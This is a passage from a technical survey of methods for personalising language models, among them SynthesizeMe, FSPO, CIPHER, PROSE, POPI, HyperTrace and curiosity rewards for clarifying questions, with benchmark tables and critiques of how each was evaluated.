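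Ryan's own method, SynthesizeMe, writes the inferred profile as text. A language model guesses why the user made each past choice, and the system keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices. The model then summarises these explanations as a short persona, which goes into the judge's prompt with a few of the user's most informative choices. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. Both accuracies are still well below those of the generic reward model in the table. Adding the personas and selected choices to that reward model raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 1.6 points on PRISM, both within the margins of error.

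The personas were only loosely tied to the people they described. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini classified 56% of the personas from the largest model as matching the right person's statement, but about 46% as matching a random person's.

Personalised methods look better on comparisons designed to depend on personal taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote two good answers to each real question, one that covered what the asker had wanted and one that avoided it. VPL and GPO beat a generic model trained on the same data by 6 to 10 points in two of three subject areas. But InternLM2-7B, an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the asker, was more accurate than both in all three. The benchmark has only one question per person, so the personalised methods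 had little to learn from about each one.

Results also depend heavily on the test setup. VPL reached 89.8% on new PersonalLLM users in Xu's study and 50.0%, no better than guessing, in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026). Both studies used small language models for VPL, so the difference probably comes from how they built the simulated users or the pairs.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering all six methods. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit a particular person. A language model wrote 64 candidate explanations with a summary of the person in its prompt, and each method picked one. ROUGE-L scored each pick by how much its wording overlapped with a reference based on that person's own review. The training comparisons also came from ROUGE-L, not from choices people made. A person's reviews show how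 they write, which may differ from what they like to read.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Small ranking network, no comparisons from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

The study's own method, the ranking network in the last row, did about as well as VPL. It reads a summary of the user but needs no comparisons from them. SynthesizeMe's picks were close to random. When the researchers gave each user somebody else's fitted weights or past choices, the score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so the differences in the table have almost nothing to do with what the methods inferred about individuals. Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute this to the 64 candidates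 already being personalised, since the model that wrote them had the user's summary in its prompt.

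## FSPO: learning from simulated users to read a real user's choices

Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) puts a few of a user's past choices into the language model's input as text, and trains the model to write what someone who made those choices would like. VPL, LoRe and PReF instead convert the choices into numbers before personalising. FSPO therefore stores no user vector and needs no further training for a new user. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained the model on simulated users and then tested it on real people.

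### Each user as a small task

Language models can often pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, but small ones are not especially good at this with preferences. When Singh and colleagues showed Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, several choices by a simulated user, its responses beat its usual ones only 63% of the time. FSPO improves this skill through *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Here each user is a task, and one training step works as follows:

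1. The system picks a user and draws four or eight of that user's recorded choices. Each consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one.
2. It puts these choices in the model's input, followed by the prompt from another of the same user's choices.
3. It adjusts the model to favour the response that the user chose for this last prompt.

Suppose one user has always picked simple explanations and another technical ones. Each user's input contains their earlier choices and ends with "How are beaches formed?", but training favours the simple answer for the first user and the technical one for the second. The model can get both right only by using the earlier choices. When the same user comes up again, the system draws a different set of that user's choices.

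The loss is a variant of DPO called IPO. If $C$ stands for the choices in the input, $\pi$ for the model and $\pi_0$ for its starting version, the loss for one example is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid C,x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid C,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid C,x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid C,x)}.$$

Here $h$ is the lead that training has given the chosen response. If simulated users always make the same choice between two responses, DPO has the same problem as VPL's reward model and keeps increasing this lead. IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises any lead beyond it. The two losses performed about equally well.

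If $p$ is the share of users with the same choices in the input who would pick A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's lead is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. In the brief-or-detailed population, users pick the brief answer 56% of the time, so the best lead for brevity is 12% of the target when the input contains no choices. After one brief choice, the chance that the next is also brief is 71%, and the best lead rises to 43%. After one detailed choice, the best lead for brevity is −27%, so the model should favour detail. These values follow from Bayes' rule, although FSPO never computes a posterior. A real model will only approximate them, and only for users who resemble those it trained on.

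### Over a million invented choices

No public dataset had enough choices from enough people, so Singh and colleagues generated 1.38 million examples, mostly with language models. They cover three domains:

- *Reviews* asks for reviews of films, programmes and books. Users want them positive or negative, or concise or verbose.
- *ELIX*, short for "Explain Like I'm X", asks for explanations at a suitable level. The easy version has five levels of education. The hard version has 550 users with different expertise, such as a doctoral student in computer science.
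- *Roleplay* asks everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend. Its 1,500 users differ in age, gender, location and a long list of tastes.

A language model simulates each user by reading the user's description and choosing between two responses. It compares each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs where its choice changed.

The team wanted diverse responses because a choice between two similar ones reveals little about the user. Drawing many answers from one model produces little variety. Even at a high randomness setting, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The team had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. For learning to cook, these included watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. This method, with several models writing the answers, lowered the similarity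 to 0.71.

They also wanted each simulated user to be consistent. If a description does not mention diet, the user might choose vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The model then learns to ignore earlier choices because they don't help predict later ones, much as VPL's reward model learned to ignore its user vector. To prevent this, GPT-4o checked whether each description was detailed enough to settle each choice. If it was not, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added to the description a preference that would explain the pick. The team then used the finished description to relabel all the user's choices.

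This made choices much more predictable. When the team sampled the same choices repeatedly, the average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where 0.69 is a coin toss. That is equivalent to a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

Singh and colleagues call diversity and consistency crucial for transfer to real people, but they did not train a model on data without either one. They showed that their data became more varied and more consistent, but did not show that the model needed this. Too much consistency could even be harmful, because real people sometimes click carelessly, and a model trained on users who hardly ever do may infer too much from a single choice.

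The paper's ablations varied the amount of data. On Roleplay, using 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of each user's choices gave win rates of 70.1%, 69.5%, 78.3% and 82.6%.

### Results with simulated users

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, given the simulated user's true description, chose a system's response over the unmodified Llama model's. These are the results for Roleplay, including those on the *FSPO* project page.

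| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 50.0% |
| Unmodified model with the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO on all users' pooled choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Unmodified model with the true description | 90.9% |

FSPO closes 80% of the profile gap measured from the unmodified model. Pooled training, which ignores who the user is, already closes more than half of that gap. FSPO closes 55% of the remaining gap, measured from the pooled model.

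FSPO's advantage over pooled training also depends on having enough choices. It scored 65.7% with one choice in the input, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, and beat the pooled model only with eight.

ELIX was easier because an explanation written for a child is a strong clue to how the next one should sound. FSPO won 97.8% of comparisons in the easy version and 91.8% in the hard one, but the unmodified model won 92.4% and 81.4% when its prompt included the user's choices.

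On Reviews, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of user in its training data and 73.6% for users with combined tastes, such as concise and negative. One published example shows the limits of a small model. Asked to review *The Dark Knight* for a user who liked long, hostile reviews, it wrote a long, hostile review of the sequel instead.

### Writing a description first

In the two-step version of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from their choices, then writes the response with both in its input. Simulated users already have descriptions, so the model can learn to predict them during training. The extra step raised the win rate by 7.7 points on Roleplay. On Reviews, it added about 12 points for the kinds of user the model was trained on and 11 for combined tastes.

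The Roleplay result almost matches the true-profile baseline. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model effectively recovered the true descriptions, but their own example suggests it did not. The user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes dark humour and is interested in living in a van. The model described her as a thoughtful nature lover who values human connection and sustainability. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens, conservation work and animal shelters. These are sensible ideas for many people, but none of them uses her travel or writing.

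Different profiles can produce equal win rates. As in the P-RLHF test, the true-profile baseline is not an upper limit, because it received only an instruction.

### Fifty people

For the published human study, the team recruited 50 people, balanced by gender and continent, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. The team had fixed these pairs in advance and computed FSPO's responses for all 512 possible patterns of choices.

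Participants then answered eleven new questions, choosing each time between a response based on their nine choices and one from a baseline. They preferred FSPO's response to the unmodified model's 68.2% of the time. Against a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the same dataset, without any information about the user, FSPO won 72.3%. The average of the two is the 70% that the *FSPO* project page reports. With at most 550 answers per baseline, each figure has a 95% margin of error of at least four points. (An earlier version of the study, with 25 people, found 71.2% and 72.3%.)

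The team controlled for some obvious biases, so FSPO did not win simply by writing more. They told the unmodified model to match FSPO's average length of about 250 words and to write in plain paragraphs, and they compared only responses with the same number of viewpoints.

The human study included neither the pooled IPO model nor responses based on another participant's choices. On simulated users, the pooled model beat the unmodified one 72.4% of the time, a higher rate than FSPO achieved with people. FSPO's result with people could therefore come entirely from answers that are better for everyone, rather than from personalisation. PReF's human study lacked the same control.

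### What lies between 87% and 70%

Without the description step, FSPO's Roleplay model won 82.6% of comparisons with the unmodified model on simulated users and 68.2% with people, a difference of about 14 points. The 17-point difference between the headline win rate with simulated users, 87%, and the human result does not measure what FSPO loses with real people, because the 87% is an average over three domains and the human study used only the Roleplay model. That average matches the published figures if Roleplay is counted with the written description and Reviews without it.

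The automatic and human evaluations also treated close comparisons differently. The automatic evaluation dropped comparisons in which GPT-4o's answer depended on the order of the responses, which were probably the closest ones. If they made up 30% of the total, counting them as ties would lower the 82.6% to about 73%. Human participants saw each pair once, and all their choices counted.

People also choose inconsistently. Suppose they pick the response they really prefer 80% of the time, as in the brief-or-detailed example. A perfect system would then win only 80% of comparisons, and a win rate of 68.2% would mean that FSPO's response was the better one in 80% of pairs. FSPO would then be doing almost as well with real users as with simulated ones.

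However, GPT-4o's judgments may be wrong about what people like. As in PReF's test on the extended PRISM data, language models both made the training choices and judged the results. Their judgments are fair for simulated users, whose tastes are whatever the simulator chooses, but are a weaker guide to what real users like. The work on MyScholarQA, a personalised research assistant, found that language-model judges miss things people value. The human result shows that training on invented users can produce responses that real people prefer, but not how much of that preference comes from the model reading their choices correctly.

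Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on real choices from PRISM, where it predicted held-out preferences with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. FSPO's result is far above the 60% to 65% that the best methods reached in the independent comparisons. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, which can produce six pairs. If some of these pairs were in the model's input and others in the test, the input would have revealed part of the answer. The team does not report whether it prevented this overlap.

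### A larger human test and later versions of the idea

The best evidence on the missing control comes from a study of a different method, P-RLHF. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after their original ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a P-RLHF model with a stored vector for that person, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, an unmodified Llama model, and a Llama model with a written profile of the person in its prompt.

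After the first response, participants chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the model with the written profile 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the unmodified one, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. So about three quarters of the improvement required no information about the individual. FSPO might do better, since it uses the choices themselves.

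Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When it read the participants' real conversations, its average rankings closely matched the human ones, except that it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. It identified a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulator can therefore predict average preferences reasonably well but still be poor at predicting an individual's preferences, which FSPO needs to learn. More advanced simulators may do better, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that agreement among several simulators cannot replace a check with real people.

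Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) reran FSPO as a baseline in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, with twenty examples per user. Their users differ in how they weigh qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and a reward model scored the responses. FSPO was the best existing method in one of four settings, where it scored 0.78 and the unmodified model scored 0.72. In another setting, FSPO scored 0.38 and the unmodified model scored 0.37. No people took part, so the study does not test whether the human result replicates.

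Other work changes which part of the system learns to adapt. *One Adapts to Any* applies meta-learning to a personal reward model instead of the model that generates text. In POPI, Chen and colleagues reuse FSPO's three datasets but train the written summary of the user directly, so that it can also guide a model whose weights they cannot change. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) kept the text-generating model frozen and learned a better instruction for adapting to users, but the benefit did not carry over to new users. FSPO's gains over plain prompting may therefore depend on changing the model's weights.

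## CIPHER: a written preference inferred from a user's edits

FSPO learns from choices that users have to be asked to make, but people who use a writing assistant also signal their preferences unprompted when they correct its drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a test setting built around these corrections. It also introduces CIPHER, a method for this setting that stores the preferences it infers as short phrases in plain English.

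In each round of PRELUDE, the user supplies a context, such as the notes for an email. The assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it until it suits them. The round is scored by the Levenshtein distance between the two versions, which is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The assistant tries to minimise the total distance over all rounds. There is no separate training period, and the language model's weights never change. Fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would be expensive, and it could invalidate the original model's safety testing.

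### The loop

One round of CIPHER works as follows:

1. The system turns the new context into an embedding and retrieves the most similar past contexts (one or five in the experiments).
2. If it retrieved several, the language model condenses the preferences stored with them into one phrase.
3. The model writes a draft with that phrase in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit is larger than a set tolerance, the model compares the two versions and writes a new phrase that explains the difference. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the phrase it used for the draft.
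6. The system stores the phrase with the embedding of the context.

Without the tolerance in step 5, the model would have to explain an empty edit and would infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft had already met them.

Suppose Maria's notes say that Thursday's meeting with a colleague, Ada Okafor, is now at 3 pm. CIPHER's memory is empty, so it writes a standard email: "Dear Dr Okafor, I hope you are well. Our meeting on Thursday is now at 3 pm. Kind regards, Maria". Maria changes this to "Hi Ada, Our meeting on Thursday is now at 3 pm. Maria". Measured in words instead of tokens, the edit distance is 10, with two replacements and eight deletions. The model infers the preference "informal, no pleasantries" from the edit, and CIPHER stores this phrase with the notes.

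Next, Maria has to tell a grant officer that a report will be late. The memory contains only one email, so CIPHER retrieves it, although the two situations have little in common. The new draft reads "Hi Samuel, The report will be two days late. Maria". She changes it to "Dear Mr Mensah, I am sorry, but the report will be two days late. Kind regards, Maria", an edit distance of 9. CIPHER now stores "formal, apologetic, full closing" with the second set of notes. It leaves the first phrase unchanged, rather than revising it to "informal with colleagues", and relies on retrieval to find the right phrase next time.

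### What an edit reveals

Maria's edit to a draft shows which words she objected to and what she wanted in their place, whereas a choice between two drafts shows only which one she likes better, and she may like neither. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit supplies three kinds of training data: a text to imitate, a comparison in which the edited version is preferred to the draft, and a measure of how bad the draft was.

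An edit can still have several explanations. After the first email, Maria might dislike formality, want shorter emails, or know Ada well. The second edit makes a general dislike of formality unlikely. Some edits have nothing to do with taste, such as changing 3 pm to 4 pm because the draft had the time wrong. The parts a user leaves alone are ambiguous too, since people often stop editing when a text is good enough.

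Misra's team studied how much these unfinished edits matter. For their theory, they assume that users' edits tend towards an ideal policy $\pi^*$ in a particular way. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

The assumption is that if the ideal policy is four times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are four times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. Pairs of drafts and edited versions then follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO can learn from them. Imitating the edited text works well when users fix everything, but it copies any faults they leave. The comparison remains correct after a partial fix because the edited version is still better than the draft.

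The experiments partly confirmed this. On summaries, a small Llama model without extra training needed edits equal to about 95% of its draft's length. Training it to imitate users who fixed everything lowered this to 54%, but training it to imitate users who fixed only some things left it at 93%. DPO did better than imitation with the second kind of user, at 83%, and worse with the first, at 108%. Training on both losses gave 21% and 36%. However, this took 20,000 simulated edits, far more than one person would make.

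### Summaries and emails for a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, writing summaries and writing emails, for 200 rounds each. GPT-4 served as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user's preference depended on the source of the text, which the assistant was never told. There were five sources for summaries and four for emails. In the summary task, for instance, the user wanted news articles summarised as playful stories for young children and Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points.

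GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first judged whether the draft suited the preference, and edited the draft only if the answer was no. When the researchers skipped the first stage, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that already suited the preference.

The table shows the total number of tokens edited over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. The CIPHER results are for the version that retrieves five contexts with MPNet embeddings.

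| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, but stating a preference before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| One preference inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |

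CIPHER closed 37% of the profile gap on summaries and 72% on emails. The user edited an average of 165 tokens per CIPHER summary, compared with 241 without learning and 33 with the true preference. Using a single preference for all sources made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because a Wikipedia summary written as a children's story needs more editing than a plain one.

CIPHER succeeded on the email task even though its retrieved contexts came from the right source only about 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Its success therefore can't have come from finding emails of the same kind. The rule for small edits may explain it. Whenever the user accepts a draft, CIPHER again stores the phrase used to write it, so a phrase that suits several kinds of email could spread through the memory.

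On summaries, retrieval was right 76% of the time, and the most common failure was in inferring the preference behind an edit. The model often missed "brief" and "second-person narrative", even when the edits clearly showed them. Condensing several phrases into one lost more detail. The prompt may have contributed, since it specified a short phrase and only "widely used" preferences.

A few people also took part, judging by preferences the researchers had assigned to them. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries. CIPHER's summaries won 73.3% of comparisons with the system that had past edits in its prompt, and about a quarter of comparisons with the system that had the true preference. In another test, three people edited a mixed set of 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, and 77% of those based on the true preference.

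These results compare the methods as they performed in 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so a current assistant might explain edits better and need fewer of them.

### A stricter test of CIPHER

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports several weaknesses in PRELUDE. Four of its five summary preferences included some version of "brief", and others, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway. A draft that met two thirds of a preference could pass the yes-or-no check and receive an edit distance of zero. Edit distance also varied a lot between drafts written from the same preference, and its correlation with the accuracy of the inferred preference was only −0.43.

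In their replacement, PLUME, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, so the assistant's draft can't influence it. An LLM judge then rates, from −2 to 2, how clearly the assistant's own version shows each part of the true preference. They also introduced PROSE, a method that writes a description of the user, drafts a text from it, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's earlier texts do not support. The table gives averages over both tasks and four language models.

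| Method | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No preference information | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, adapted to whole texts | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE with one draft and no checks | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| User's past texts in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and past texts together | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preference in the prompt | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE with one draft and no checks is essentially CIPHER with better prompts, so about two thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from rewording the prompts. Dropping unsupported parts of the inferred preference added less than two percentage points.

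The user's past texts worked better than any description of them, most clearly for preferences about form. When a user wanted everything in the style of a tweet, the models described the hashtags and emojis but not the overall format. But with GPT-4o, PROSE did better than past texts on preferences about tone, such as "be sharply critical".

### How many choices a written profile needs

A written profile can also be inferred from a user's choices between responses. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, measured how the profile's quality depends on the number of choices used to infer it. In their RPR ("reasonable preference reversal") dataset, each of two responses to a prompt is better by some sensible standard, so only information about the user can determine which one is better. For example, of two essays defending pineapple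 on pizza, one covers nutrition and history and the other covers the economics.

GPT-4 Turbo simulated the choices of five users, each with a written profile of about a paragraph. In a separate step, it took 2 to 32 of a user's choices, grouped them by theme, drafted a profile, criticised the draft and revised it. A reward model then used the inferred profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts.

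| | No profile | 2 choices | 8 choices | 32 choices | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Share of the gap closed | 0% | 40% | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy for user 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy for user 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

User 3's tastes conflicted with the reward model's defaults, so two choices already helped a great deal. User 5 gained almost nothing between 8 and 32 choices, and even the true profile predicted this user poorly.

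Pitis and colleagues separate two sources of error. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between a user's scores for two responses, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the difference that the reward model computes after reading profile $c$. If $c$ is the true profile and $\hat c$ the inferred one, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta - \hat\Delta_{c}| + |\hat\Delta_{c} - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

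The first term on the right is the error in applying a correct profile, and the second is the error added by inferring the profile. In the experiment, the reward model got about 20% of choices wrong with the true profile, and using a profile inferred from 32 choices added four percentage points. Better inference could therefore remove only a small part of the total error.

The test was easier than it would be with real people. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the "true" profiles with the same prompt later used to infer them, so they were already the kind of text that the prompt produces. The researchers also picked five profiles that led to consistent and clearly different choices. The test measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how well a model would write from these profiles.

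### POPI: training the summary for its effect

CIPHER and PROSE rely on an ordinary language model to describe the user's preferences. In POPI, Chen and colleagues train a model, the summariser, to write this description from the user's past choices. A second model, the generator, answers prompts with the description in its input. They train both models on the DPO loss, which is low when the description makes the generator favour the response that the user chose.

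In the first stage of training, the generator stays fixed while the summariser writes several summaries for each user, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the lowest loss more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original summariser keeps the summaries readable. It also made them shorter, which the researchers had not planned. An optional second stage fixes the summariser and trains the generator.

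The next table gives win rates against the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B on FSPO's three datasets, with GPT-4o as judge.

| System | ELIX | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summary | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI summary, generator unchanged | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Past choices, generator trained | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| LoRe-style user vector, generator trained | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
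| POPI, both trained | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

Training the summariser made a large difference, and on ELIX it cut the average summary from 536 tokens to 53. The past choices took up 3,175 tokens.

The comparison with past choices is less convincing. Training a generator on past choices is essentially FSPO, which won 82.6% on Roleplay in its own paper but only 38.7% here. Chen's team trained on 20,000 examples per dataset, far fewer than FSPO used, so their version may be much weaker than the original. They also had the simulated users' true descriptions but showed them only to the judge, so the gap between POPI's profiles and the true descriptions is unknown.

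### HyperTrace: several explanations at once

CIPHER stores one explanation for each edit, even when others fit equally well. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps five written hypotheses about the user, each with a weight, and learns from the user's choices rather than edits. After each choice, a language model scores the candidate responses as if each hypothesis were true, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the scores into the probability of the user's choice under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then updates the weights.

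Maria's first edit could mean that she wants short emails or that she wants informal ones. Suppose each hypothesis starts with a weight of 50%, and she then picks a long, chatty draft to a colleague over a short, stiff one. If the probability of that choice is 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, their weights become 20% and 80%. If the system had stored only "wants short emails", it would have had no other hypothesis to favour instead.

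Five sentences cannot cover every possible user, so HyperTrace also revises them as evidence arrives. It drops hypotheses with little weight, merges near-duplicates and adds hypotheses about other qualities in their place. It ignores choices that reveal little about taste, which made up 49% of the turns in PRISM. At the end of a conversation, it moves the hypotheses into a long-term memory sorted by topic. Before answering, it condenses the most relevant ones into a single profile, so the generator does not average over possible users.

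Shen's team tested HyperTrace with GPT-5 on 50 PRISM participants and 50 simulated users from the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark. The closest competing method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, keeps one running summary of up to ten points. After 20 turns, HyperTrace correctly predicted 61.4% of the PRISM participants' choices, compared with 54.4% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. On PersonaMem-v2, which has more candidates per choice, HyperTrace predicted 37.7% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 30.4%. The test did not include a baseline with access to the users' true profiles.

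The five hypotheses probably do not explain this lead. A version that kept them but had no long-term memory scored 54.9% on PRISM, about the same as the running summary. Removing the filter for uninformative choices lowered accuracy to 50.5%. The paper's ablations do not include a version with one hypothesis and everything else intact, which would be the direct test. The full system costs 2.8 cents per turn, and a version that gives the easier steps to a smaller model reached 58.8% for 1.3 cents.

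### Text or vectors

Maria could read "informal, no pleasantries" and add "with colleagues", but she could do nothing useful with a list of 512 numbers. The MyScholarQA study looked at what people do when they can correct their own profiles. A readable profile can still be inaccurate, as SynthesizeMe's loosely matched personas showed. Corrections can also be incomplete. One simulated HyperTrace user asked the system not to remember an interest in classic African literature. The system recorded the request but kept closely related hypotheses about postcolonial literature, which ended up in the final profile.

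Text summaries can also work with other models. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models without further training. On average, answers written with the summaries beat each model's ordinary answers in 71% of comparisons on ELIX, 80% on Reviews and 53% on Roleplay. The user vectors in their comparison work only with the generator that trained on them. But the summaries made Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse on Roleplay, where it won only 38% of comparisons. And on ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 did better with the user's past choices than with the summaries, at 79% against 71%, which suggests that a strong model may not need the summary.

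A written profile is useful only if the model follows it. Pitis and colleagues told several models to look for bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still preferred the normally better response 87% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Summaries lose information too. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, Chen's team trained one generator on users' original data and another on POPI's summaries. The generator trained on the original data predicted choices more accurately on all four test sets, by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. A summary could include some of the lost information, such as the exact strength of each taste in VISTA's food test. Other qualities, such as the rhythm of someone's emails, are easier to show than to describe. On PLUME, giving the model both the written description and the user's own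 texts worked better than anything except giving it the true preference.

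## Curiosity reward: finding hidden preferences by asking questions

The methods so far all use something the user has left behind, such as choices, edits or old texts. A new user has no such history, so Bayes' rule returns the prior, which is the same for every new user, and the best the system can do is write for the population. People with long histories can be in the same position when they ask about something new, like the person whose mathematics questions don't reveal how they want biology explained.

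VPL has new users choose between prepared responses, but an assistant in conversation can ask them any question. The curiosity reward is a training method that rewards an assistant for asking questions whose answers reveal what kind of user it is talking to.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the response by more than the question costs the user in time and patience. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, express the gain as a formula. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's answer to question $q$, and $U(y)$ the value of response $y$ to the user, then

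$$V(q \mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,q,o]\Big]-\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h].$$

The first term is the expected value of the best response after hearing the answer. The second is the expected value of the best response without asking.

In the brief-or-detailed population, writing briefly for everyone satisfies 60% of users. If the assistant asks "Brief or detailed?" and everyone answers truthfully, it satisfies 100%, so asking raises satisfaction by 40 percentage points. In the population with a 91–9 split, asking raises it by only 9 points. If being asked annoys people as much as a 10-point drop in satisfaction, the assistant should ask in the first population but not the second.

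The value of a question also depends on what the response is for. Pranav M R's team give the example of someone who requests an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

The formula counts only the immediate benefit of the next question, so it can undervalue questions whose benefit comes later. In the 91–9 population, one comparison never changes what the system writes, so the formula gives it a value of zero, but two comparisons together gain about two points.

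### Models that ask too little, or ask everyone the same thing

Language models do not ask good questions by default. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 leading models on ten reasoning tasks with simulated users. Each user cared about a few of 20 to 25 qualities, such as empathy or the amount of jargon, and revealed a preference only when asked about it. The models could ask up to five questions but asked about 1.4 on average. In 29% of cases, the model's personalised response suited the user less well than a generic one.

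According to the formula, asking a question can't lower the expected value of the response, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. Individual cases can still go wrong through bad luck, but the 29% figure suggests that the models often drew the wrong conclusions from the answers. Trying to personalise also lowered accuracy on mathematical problems by 3.5%, although accuracy on social reasoning rose by 3.1%. All 21 models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

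One remedy is to train a model by reinforcement learning on whole conversations and reward it when the final response suits the user. Bose and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as a baseline for CAPE. The trained model closed 55% to 76% of the profile gap, compared with 18% to 31% without the training. On three of the four tasks, however, it did worse than a method that asks no questions and uses the average person's profile for everyone.

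The trained model had largely stopped adapting its questions to users' answers. When two users gave different answers to the same question, it changed its next question at most 28% of the time, and never on the mathematics problems. In one example, eight users with entirely different preferences got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about.

A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation gives the model little information about which questions helped. If the model asks one useful question and four useless ones, and the final response is good, all five questions get the same credit. This makes it easier for the model to learn a fixed list of questions that works acceptably for most people than to learn to choose each question based on the user's earlier answers.

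### A reward after every turn

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward during the conversation. Its method, CURIO, trains an assistant using three other language models. One simulates the user, and another scores the finished conversation. The third, the *user model*, assigns a probability to every possible type of user after each turn, based on the conversation so far.

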